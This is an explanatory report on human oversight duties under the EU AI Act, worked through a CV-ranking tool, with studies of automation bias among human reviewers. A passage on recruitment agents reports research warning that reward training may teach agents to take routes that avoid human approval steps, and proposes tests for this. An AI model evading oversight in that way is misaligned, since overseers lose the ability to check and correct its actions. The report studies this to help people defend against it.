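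| (d) Disregard, override or reverse it | Controls to move a candidate, switch off the ranking or reopen a rejection | Procedure for each, with any time limits | Override and reverse decisions with several recruiters logged in |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Stop control that returns the list to order of arrival | Who may stop the tool, and what happens to unfinished work | Stop it halfway through a batch |

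Engineers can help with monitoring more than with anything else in the table. Almost all the practices recommended in aai-institute's engineering guide, *Human Oversight*, serve the duty to make a system observable, for example through dashboard warnings. But a warning is of little use to a recruiter who doesn't know what it means. Suppose the tool's CV reader misses qualifications that applicants list in table format. In a trial, the company could include 20 such CVs among 260 and give the recruiters only the instructions for use. If the recruiters see the warning but can't explain why the scores are low, the company has enabled them to monitor the tool but not to understand it.

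The Act requires less on automation bias than one might expect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the provider's duty as enabling awareness of the bias, and the division of responsibility between provider and deployer as asymmetric. A recruiter can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. A permanent banner reading "scores may be wrong" might satisfy the wording of point (b), but people would soon stop noticing it.

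The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, proposes a more demanding measure, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The guideline is non-binding and came out of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox. The deployer uses the mode before launch and in training, then analyses how its staff responded. AESIA would restrict the mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. In the ranking tool, the mode could place a well-qualified invented applicant at rank 240 of 260. Recruiters who never look that far down will miss the applicant however carefully they read the top of the list, and it is useful to learn this before the tool is sold.

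Recruiters can misinterpret the tool's output even if every explanation is accurate. If rewording the same CV moves its score by five points, the tool cannot reliably separate 41 from 44, however precise those scores look. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the result. For example, the tool might show that the applicant would have ranked 30th with the required licence. The company should check how recruiters understand what the tool shows them. If eight out of twelve believe that a score of 41 means a 41% chance of doing the job well, the interface needs to change.

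Point (d) uses the verbs disregard, override and reverse, and the draft European standard has a separate clause for each. A recruiter disregards a score by deciding without it, overrides a ranking by replacing it, and reverses a decision by undoing its effects. Reversal is the hardest to provide because moving an applicant back up the list achieves little once the employer has sent a rejection, so the company might hold rejections for two days. Point (d) also covers the choice not to use the system in a particular case. A recruiter filling a post unlike any in the training data should be able to switch the ranking off without asking the software company.

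Article 14(4)(e) requires a ranking tool to halt "in a safe state" when someone stops it. If someone stops the tool after it has scored 150 of 260 applications, the other 110 may end up at the bottom of the list or disappear from view. For this tool, a safe state would keep every application visible, remove the incomplete ranking and hold any unsent rejections. An assessor can check this in ten minutes if they stop the tool mid-job rather than while it is idle.

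### Two people for remote identification

For remote biometric identification systems such as the stadium cameras, Article 14(5) also requires two people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14(4) only requires the provider to enable human oversight, but under Article 14(5) its measures must "ensure" that the two confirmations take place. The safest design sends stewards no alert until the second person has confirmed the match. The draft standard has clauses on technically preventing unreviewed identifications and on keeping the reviewers independent.

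Two reviewers will confirm far fewer false matches if they judge independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm about one in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and agrees with it, the figure stays at one in ten. The real figure will usually lie between these, because a close lookalike tends to fool both reviewers. The provider should test the release version with lookalikes, and try to trigger an alert with a single confirmation or with one person using two accounts.

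The exception for police, migration, border and asylum authorities depends on EU or national law, so a police force cannot decide on its own that a second check is too slow. Where the law does lift the rule, it removes only the second check, and the remaining officer must still be able to understand a match and reject it. A football club enforcing its own list of banned fans would not normally qualify for the exception.

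The Act's definition of identification, in Osborne Clarke's copy, refers to comparison with a reference database and sets no minimum size. One passage in AESIA's guide could mislead the club's supplier on this point. It describes identification as a search through an entire population, distinguishes this from "recognition" within a limited group, and says that the Act refers to identification. A club with 300 names on its list might conclude from this that the two-person rule does not apply to it.

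### Where the evidence belongs

Evidence on oversight is spread over several parts of the file, and an assessor can check it most easily by following one risk through all of them. Take the CV reader that misses qualifications in tables, which causes some strong candidates to rank near the bottom. Under Annex IV, as the European Commission reproduces it, and Article 13, the file should contain the following:

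| Part of the file | Content for this risk |
|---|---|
| Risk management system (part 5) | How often the fault occurs, whom it harms, and what risk remains after engineers have improved the reader |
| Assessment of oversight measures (point 2(e)) | Why the company chose a warning and a weekly sample, and which alternatives it rejected |
| Monitoring, functioning and control (part 3) | How the warning works and who sees it |
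| Instructions for use (Article 13(3)(d)) | What a recruiter should do about a warning, and how many low-ranked applications to sample |
| Test reports (point 2(g)) | Dated and signed results of the trial in which recruiters met the fault |

Point 2(e) and part 3 overlap, and it is easy to write the same text for both. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the measures needed, including those that help deployers interpret the output, so describing the override button in both places is not enough.

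Point 2(g) may be the best argument for testing oversight with real people. It requires the documentation to include the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with "other relevant requirements" in Section 2 of Chapter III, which includes Article 14. A provider that has a metric for accuracy and none for oversight would struggle to explain why oversight is not relevant to a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act does not specify the metric, so the company could choose, for instance, the share of planted errors that recruiters catch in a trial.

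The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to be complete, correct and clear. They must also describe the oversight measures and any foreseeable circumstances in which the tool may put fundamental rights at risk. "Recruiters should exercise appropriate judgement" does not describe a measure. "Read a sample of low-ranked applications each week" does, but it needs a sample size. If 2% of low-ranked applications are there by mistake, a random sample of 20 has a one in three chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 149 has a 95% chance. The recruiter must also recognise the mistake, so the company should derive the sample size from its own trial and explain its reasoning to the employer.

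### How far existing methods test oversight

Published methods for verifying human oversight seldom include observing people as they carry it out. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues at research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, December 2025) sets out to translate the Act into concrete checks. It groups the duties under eleven requirements. Seven come from the EU expert group's ethics guidelines, and the paper adds quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It divides these into 48 sub-requirements and matches them with 66 verification methods. The methods come from standards, an auditors' manual and data protection law, or from the research literature where those sources were too vague.

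The team labelled each method as a control, which checks processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures how a system behaves under specified conditions. All seven methods for human oversight are controls, whereas five of the seven for robustness and safety are tests. Of the 66 methods overall, 13 are tests.

Despite the label, an assessor could check several of the seven methods by trying the finished product, for example by testing whether an operator can take over "at any time". Only the check on governance is satisfied by definition once the company has "defined and documented" its arrangements, while another looks for tamper-evident records. The choice of methods is a bigger problem. Three of them concern users' consent, preferences and opt-outs, which Article 14 does not mention, and none concerns automation bias or the two-person rule. Buscemi and colleagues write that tests provide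 the empirical evidence of compliance, so a provider that used only this part of their mapping would have no such evidence for oversight. However, they present the mapping as a starting point for others to extend, and it predates the draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias.

The case study covers a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish company Scania. Its entry for manual override records that engineers and operators can override decisions and relabel data "during development", but Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use. An assessor working down the list could mark the item as complete without anyone having checked whether a person can override the system in a moving truck.

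AESIA's list of suggested documentation has a similar gap. Its 32 items are all manuals, requirements or governance documents. One is a manual for the forced error mode, but the list does not include the results of using that mode. Eleven items come from the deployer alone, and the provider may not have met the deployer when it assesses itself.

### Common faults

A tidy file can therefore describe a tool that people cannot oversee. These faults are common enough, or easy enough to commit, that an assessor should look for each of them in the running product:

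- Nobody has pressed the stop button on the release version, or the button hides the ranking while the tool continues to score applications in the background.
- The reviewer sees only the score. The CV is two clicks away, so agreeing with the tool is much faster than checking it.
- Agreeing takes one click, but overriding requires a written reason. The log needs reasons, and the company can avoid this bias by asking for one in both cases.
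- Warnings appear on so many applications that recruiters dismiss them by habit.
- The developers were the test subjects. They know where the tool goes wrong, and a new recruiter does not.
- The instructions describe controls that the company removed or renamed in a later version.
- The company has left a risk to the deployer because the built-in fix was expensive, although the file gives technical infeasibility as the reason.

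The reviewer who sees only a score is the most serious case, because training cannot make up for missing information. It is also the easiest to detect, because the assessor can sit at a recruiter's screen, choose a low-ranked application and try to decide whether the ranking is fair.

### Agents that act between human checks

The ranking tool produces a list and does nothing more until a person acts, whereas an agent plans and carries out many steps by itself. The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, interview them by chat, book meetings and draft rejection emails. These agents are high-risk under the same point of Annex III as the ranking tool, so their providers must offer all five abilities.

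Suppose such an agent processes 90 applicants overnight, in about 30 steps each, and a recruiter looks at the results in the morning. The ability to reverse decisions is weakened most, because if the agent sent 60 rejections at 2 a.m., the recruiter can apologise but cannot undo them. A stop control also helps less, because everyone is asleep and because stopping halfway leaves some applicants rejected and others unread, with no obvious safe state to return to.

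Monitoring and interpretation are difficult because the recruiter would have to review 2,700 steps. If each step is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 26% of applicants will have at least one error in their case. The recruiter could read the agent's summary instead, but would then depend on the agent to report its own mistakes. Automation bias probably gets worse too, because a person who has approved a hundred sound actions is unlikely to study the next one closely.

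Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding results, may lead agents to evade oversight. If the reward depends on finishing tasks quickly, the agent could learn to favour routes that do not trigger a request for approval, even if nobody intended it. A provider could test for this by running the same tasks with and without approval steps and comparing the routes the agent takes.

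To keep the limits outside the model, Nannini and colleagues call for "privilege minimization", which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs and enforcing them in ordinary software. The email system would then block an unapproved rejection, whatever the model had generated. Recital 73, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, supports this approach by calling, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

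It is harder to decide how often a person should have to approve something. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action before it takes effect. It is wary of review after the event because harm to people's rights may be difficult to reverse, but it concedes that approving everything is often impossible at high volumes. A workable compromise for the recruitment agent would be to let it read and rank freely, but hold any message to an applicant until a recruiter releases it. This restores the ability to reverse a decision, but only if the recruiter considers each rejection individually instead of releasing all 60 at once.

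The provider must know everything the agent can do to decide sensibly where to require human approval. Nannini and colleagues regard an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's basic compliance task. They found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, and the Commission's draft guidelines from May cover when an agent is high-risk, not how to oversee one. The draft European standard does have a clause for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so its drafters evidently expect some systems to act faster than a person can respond.

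An agent's behaviour may also drift after release as the agent accumulates memory or its connected tools change. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Drift undermines human oversight because the instructions for use describe how the agent behaved in testing. If it now behaves differently, recruiters are watching for the wrong faults. A provider that cannot trace such changes has no sound basis for signing the declaration of conformity.

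## What the deployer must do and record

The software company's declaration of conformity covers its product. It does not cover how many recruiters a customer employs or what their manager tells them. Article 16(f), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider to have a system assessed. Article 26, on deployers, has no equivalent requirement. The employer makes no declaration, affixes no mark and needs nobody's approval before it starts to use the tool.

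*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a legal article, argues that lawmakers fully harmonised the provider's duties so that AI products could circulate freely in the single market. The software company can sell identical copies of its tool in Lisbon and Tallinn, and one assessment can cover both. But the recruiters in the two cities will have different workloads, training and managers.

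### Article 26 in order

Paragraph 1 of *Article 26* (official text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk) requires the employer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the instructions. Giving recruiters the manual is unlikely to be enough. For example, if the instructions call for reviewing a sample of low-ranked applications each week, the employer needs to give someone time to do it and make sure a manager notices if it isn't done.

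Under paragraph 2, the people who oversee the tool must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter may have the competence to recognise a bad ranking, training in the tool's usual faults and the authority to depart from its order, but still be unable to oversee it because she has 400 applications to clear by the evening. The Act does not mention time here, but "support" seems to require it.

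Paragraph 3 leaves the employer free to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The employer can therefore choose between six full-time recruiters and twelve part-time ones, but the wording does not allow it to drop a measure.

Under paragraph 4, an employer that controls the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. For example, if the employer's application portal cuts off every CV after two pages, the tool ranks people with long careers on incomplete information, and the employer is at fault.

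Monitoring comes next, in paragraph 5, with three levels of response:

- The employer monitors the tool as the instructions describe and, where relevant, passes what it learns to the provider.
- If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking could qualify.

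The duty to suspend in paragraph 5 refers to use "in accordance with the instructions". If the danger arises because the employer ignores the instructions, paragraph 5 does not literally require it to suspend the tool, but paragraph 1 already requires the employer to follow them.

Paragraph 6 requires the employer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Under paragraph 7, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. This duty covers existing staff who apply for an internal vacancy, but not outside applicants, who are not yet workers. It is less clear whether recruiters are "subject to" a tool they operate, but a prudent employer would tell them too, because the log records the timing of their decisions.

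Paragraph 11 requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using the tool in decisions about them. A sentence in the application form would probably be enough. The remaining paragraphs require public authorities to avoid unregistered systems, deployers to use the provider's instructions in any data protection impact assessment, and all deployers to cooperate with the authorities. Under paragraph 10, police searching for suspects in recorded footage generally need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding.

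The exemption for older systems covers "operators", which include deployers, so a private employer using an exempt tool is also exempt from these duties unless the tool's design changes significantly. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists deployers' obligations as a topic of the planned guidelines.

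### Competence after the change to AI literacy

The July 2026 amendments also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, and an employer could easily conclude that its recruiters no longer need to be competent. The old wording, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council say they relaxed the duty because it did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms.

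The amendment did not change Article 26(2), which still requires the people whom an employer assigns to human oversight to have the necessary competence. Article 4 requires only an effort, which an employer could make by running a course that half its recruiters fail. The amendment's sentence on levels of knowledge begins with "This obligation", so it limits only Article 4 and does not weaken the competence requirement in Article 26(2).

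ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers* supports this reading, since it includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" in an overseer's competence. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret provisions like this one. The Commission also seems to have intended the difference, because when it proposed the amendment, the AI Act Service Desk explained that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain.

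Until December 2027, only the weaker of the two duties, Article 4 on AI literacy, is in force. It covers every AI system, including office chatbots, and everyone who operates one on the organisation's behalf. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises in *AI literacy* that Article 4 requires no certificate, standardised course or AI officer. It still recommends recording the content, duration and participants of each measure, because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Such a record would not satisfy Article 26(2). To comply with that, the employer has to know what each recruiter can do after the course.

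### The records a careful employer keeps

Article 26 requires a private employer to keep logs, but not a file on its human oversight. Without that file, the employer would find it hard to show an authority in 2029 who was overseeing the tool in spring 2028, or whether they had time to do it. The staff code R-07 in the logs cannot be matched to a person without a dated staff list, and the logs do not show what R-07's manager had told her about departing from the ranking.

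| Record | What it should contain | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Named overseers | Each person's name, role, dates of assignment and deputy | The list names a department, or someone who left in March |
| Workload and time | Applications per person each week, hours available, and typical time per case from the log | The hours cover a third of the applications |
| Authority | A written rule that recruiters may depart from the ranking without approval, and the targets by which managers appraise them | Recruiters can meet the target only by following the ranking |
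| Training results | Each person's result in a practical exercise on the current version of the tool | Everyone passed, but the exercise contained no bad rankings |
| Departures from the ranking | The tool's rank, the recruiter's decision and reason, and any reversal by a manager | Managers reverse most of them |

Authority is the easiest of these to grant on paper but withhold in practice. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that the Act requires a person who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. This is an opinion piece with thin evidence, but the incentive it describes is plausible. A recruiter who hires badly can blame the tool if she followed its ranking, but only herself if she departed from it. Employers should therefore keep the record of departures out of individual appraisals, or recruiters will learn not to depart from the ranking.

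McClune also complains that nobody specifies who the person in the loop is. Article 26(2) leaves that choice to the deployer, which can assign contractors as well as its own staff. McClune describes companies that dismissed senior staff and rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. Before an employer cuts its recruiting team because it has bought a ranking tool, it should check whether it is dismissing the people best able to spot a bad ranking.

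### Six recruiters or two

Suppose the software company assumes in its file that a recruiter spends three minutes on each application. At 200,000 applications a year, review takes 10,000 hours. A full-time recruiter works about 1,650 hours a year, so the employer needs about six who do nothing else. If 1,600 applications arrived in one day, twice the usual number, each of the six would need more than 13 hours to review an equal share.

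The employer assigns two. Together they have 3,300 hours, a third of what the file assumes, and could use them in several ways:

| What the two recruiters do | Time per application read | Applications nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 59 seconds | None |
| Start at the top of each ranking and stop when time runs out | 3 minutes | 134,000 |
| Read 149 low-ranked applications a week, and spend the rest of their time at the top | 3 minutes | 134,000 |

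To read every application, each recruiter would have to finish about 61 an hour, all day, all year. If the software company tested its oversight measures at three minutes per application, it has no evidence of how many errors a recruiter catches in one minute.

If the recruiters start at the top instead, two-thirds of applicants are rejected because of their rank alone. The employer may also breach the data protection rule that restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

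The weekly sample is the most defensible use of two people. It takes about 390 hours a year and leaves them time to read about 58,000 applications at the top of the rankings. Most applications still go unread, but if the tool ranks strong candidates too low, the employer has a good chance of finding out. The employer can rely on sampling only if the instructions allow it in place of a full review.

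Whether the employer has broken the law depends largely on where the three-minute figure appears. If the instructions for use make it a condition of oversight, an employer whose two recruiters cannot meet it breaches Article 26(1). It probably also breaches Article 26(2), because its overseers lack support. If the figure appears only in the technical documentation, the employer may never have seen it. The software company is then more at fault, since its instructions must describe the oversight measures. The employer is still partly at fault, because it knows its volume and staffing and can see from the log how little time each application gets.

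Article 26 applies because the employer uses the tool, and it contains no exception for employers that were already understaffed. It applies even if, as the employer might argue, two recruiters could not read 200,000 applications without the tool either, and a ranking is fairer than reading in order of arrival.

The employer and the software company should settle this before the sale. The employer should disclose its expected volume, seasonal peaks and staffing, and the software company should disclose its time assumption and the trial behind it. If the numbers do not match, the employer can hire four more recruiters or restrict the tool to vacancies that attract about 66,000 applications a year in total, or the software company can design an oversight measure for two recruiters, test it and put it in the instructions. A signed record of the agreed figures would help both later. The employer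 should repeat the calculation whenever its volume or staffing changes.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess the tool's likely effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city government using the tool in the example would have to do this assessment, but the private employer is exempt. A private hospital that provides a public service would probably be covered even if it used the tool only to rank applicants for nursing jobs, because the wording refers to who the deployer is rather than whether it uses the tool to provide that service.

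The assessment has six parts, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* shows:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how the deployer implements human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

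Article 27 requires the deployer to describe its human oversight arrangements, but not to test whether they work. The description can still reveal problems. If a city government reports 800 applications per working day and two recruiters to oversee them, an official can calculate that each recruiter has 400 applications a day to oversee. The official should receive these figures, because the deployer normally has to notify the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template that the AI Office must develop.

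A deployer can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, including one by the provider. But the provider does not know how the city staffs its recruitment office, so the city must write the part on oversight itself. The city must also update the assessment when any of the six parts changes. For example, if two of its six recruiters leave, the description of oversight is out of date.

Lawmakers simplified the paperwork in July 2026. The fundamental rights impact assessment originally had to complement any data protection impact assessment that overlapped with it. In Eduverse's copy of the amended text, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in. National authorities might still ask for more. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard, so member states can require closer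 scrutiny by public deployers, although they could not add to the provider's duties in the same way.

### The right to an explanation

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if they never hear of an impact assessment. This right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, again excluding critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A job rejection could well qualify.

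The employer can give a proper explanation only if it has kept the records described above. For a reviewed application, it could say that the tool ranked the applicant 212th of 260 and that a recruiter read her CV and rejected her because she lacked a required licence. With two recruiters, the accurate explanation for most applicants would be that the tool ranked them low and nobody read their application.

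If 2,000 applicants a year asked for an explanation and each reply took half an hour, replying would also take 1,000 hours a year, almost a third of the two recruiters' available time.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision. A form letter stating that "AI assisted our review" would not do so. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues in a more sceptical commentary that the right to explanation may have limited practical effect because a similar right in data protection law overshadows it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. It could matter most when a recruiter makes the final decision, since the data protection rule mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

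Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which lawmakers did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is probably of little use to applicants until December 2027, when the rules that classify systems as high-risk begin to apply.

### When the employer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without having developed anything. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which this happens:

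- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the employer relaunches the ranking tool under its own brand for its subsidiaries, it becomes the provider even if the software is unchanged. Article 25 allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently, so the employer should have one in place before it rebrands the tool. Choosing among settings that the software company documented in its assessment should not make the employer a provider, but retraining the model on the employer's own hiring data, outside the documented limits, probably would.

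A new use for the ranking tool, such as choosing staff for redundancy, is harder to classify. The third route does not apply, because the tool was already high-risk. The second might, because a substantial modification includes a change that alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. But the employer could argue that it has not changed the system, only applied it to different people. Even if that argument succeeded, the employer would still breach Article 26(1) by using the tool contrary to its instructions.

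General-purpose tools are probably the most common trap for deployers. An employer might use an office agent to sift applications, for example, and a single recruiter with a chatbot subscription could easily do the same. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, advises deployers to prevent such use with a clear policy and, ideally, technical controls. It also recommends checking the protections in contracts that may still be running after December 2027.

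An employer that becomes the provider of a CV-sorting system must carry out the Annex VI procedure, sign the declaration, affix the CE marking and register the system. It also keeps all its deployer duties under Article 26. Its one advantage over the software company is that it can test the system with the recruiters who will oversee it, at their normal workload.

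## Testing whether the oversight works

Suppose an authority investigates a rejected application in 2029, and both the software company and the employer have kept complete files. The files show that recruiter R-07 had completed the training, was authorised in writing to depart from the ranking, and rejected the application 41 seconds after opening it. They do not show whether R-07 would have noticed a wrong ranking. Most of the rankings that R-07 accepted were probably right, and an ordinary log does not show which ones were wrong. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, someone has to measure what they do when the tool makes a mistake.

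### What records can prove

Records can settle some questions about oversight. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, sets out what a record must contain before anyone can use it to establish a legally relevant fact. The criterion applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a person was able to intervene. To answer one, a record needs:

- typing, which connects each logged event with a legal category (this click was a decision by an authorised overseer);
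- the relation on which the answer depends (this person held that authority at that moment and still had time to act).

Janssen gives the example of two AI agents in one organisation. One is allowed to read confidential deal documents, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log of their actions would contain only permitted behaviour, because it would not record whether information from the documents ended up in the messages.

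The ranking tool's log meets this standard fairly well. Combined with a dated staff list and a two-day hold on rejections, it can show that R-07 had the authority to reverse the decision and two days to do so.

Janssen's argument is sound but modest. Janssen defines a bare log as one that lacks the facts on which the answer depends, so almost by definition nobody can derive the answer from one. How much this matters depends on how many real logs are that bare. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if deployed logs already contained typing and relations, and plans to test this by giving three expert panels the same cases with different kinds of record. The July 2026 report gives the protocol but no results. Authorities also seldom have to decide from a log alone, since they can ask for contracts, staff lists and testimony.

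The criterion's exclusions matter more for human oversight. The criterion does not cover statistical properties, and Janssen presents it as necessary but not sufficient. It covers whether R-07 could have intervened on 14 March, but not how many wrong rankings R-07 catches, because that depends on behaviour over many cases. A record could meet the criterion in full even if the reviewer it describes misses every error.

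### Experiments on human overseers

Before the Act was adopted, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He proposed that public bodies be required to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before relying on it. Walter (2023) made a similar recommendation about the draft AI Act in a policy brief. Lawmakers did not adopt an explicit requirement of this kind, although the stricter reading of "effectively" in Article 14 comes close to one.

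The experiment most similar to the use of the ranking tool comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed adding task and played a game about repaying a loan. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

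Participants followed the generic and fair models equally often. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, whereas those advised by the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

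Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That makes the result more worrying for anyone who relies on human review. The professionals rejected a lot of advice but did not single out the discriminatory advice, so their rejections did little to protect applicants.

The result is less damning because correcting the generic hiring model's bias could cost participants money. They earned more if they chose applicants who performed better, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two (91% against 85%). But recruiters at work face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the model.

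*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed AI advice much more closely. Its 528 participants were in the United States, and most had little or no hiring experience. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose a white majority 90% of the time, compared with 49% without advice. When it recommended only the non-white candidates for the same jobs, they chose a white majority 9% of the time.

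Kyra Wilson, the lead author, summed up the findings in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025): "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." In the experiment, though, participants followed the AI nine times in ten even when it recommended every candidate of one race and none of the other, which is about as obvious as bias can be. Many who rated the advice as poor still followed it.

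The four qualified candidates were equally good on paper, so each choice was defensible and the bias showed only across many choices. A recruiter cannot detect this kind of error by reading one application carefully. The employer has to look for it in group statistics, such as the monthly comparison between age groups in the software company's monitoring plan.

Medical experiments test oversight by planting mistakes in the AI's output. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the errors but did not prevent most of them.

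Other experts have been much harder to sway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assisted assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a clinical threshold only 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports automation bias of 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the figure understates how often experts gave in when it was wrong. Under time pressure, they did not give in more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

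These experiments mostly measure errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges that it did not test errors of omission, where a person overlooks something because the system did not flag it. Omission may be the larger risk for the ranking tool, because a recruiter who never scrolls down to rank 240 will overlook the candidate there without being given any advice to question.

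### When oversight helps

Human oversight has worked in some settings. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at an American child-protection hotline who used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard what the caller alleged, which the tool did not take into account, so they could check the score against it.

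*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. Where studies with experts and realistic tasks did find automation bias, it was much weaker.

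This is encouraging for employers with professional recruiters, but the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Evidence from a hospital or a hotline therefore cannot replace a test of the ranking tool.

Explanations have a mixed record. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations made parole decisions fairer. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. The article argues that the law should require tests of human oversight.

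Overseers' attitudes to AI also matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, while a bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Employers should therefore be wary of choosing their most enthusiastic AI users as overseers, but they should not simply hire sceptics, who also changed more correct answers.

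### Why the override rate proves little

The easiest figure to take from a log is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. Suppose two recruiters each review 1,000 rankings, of which 40 are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
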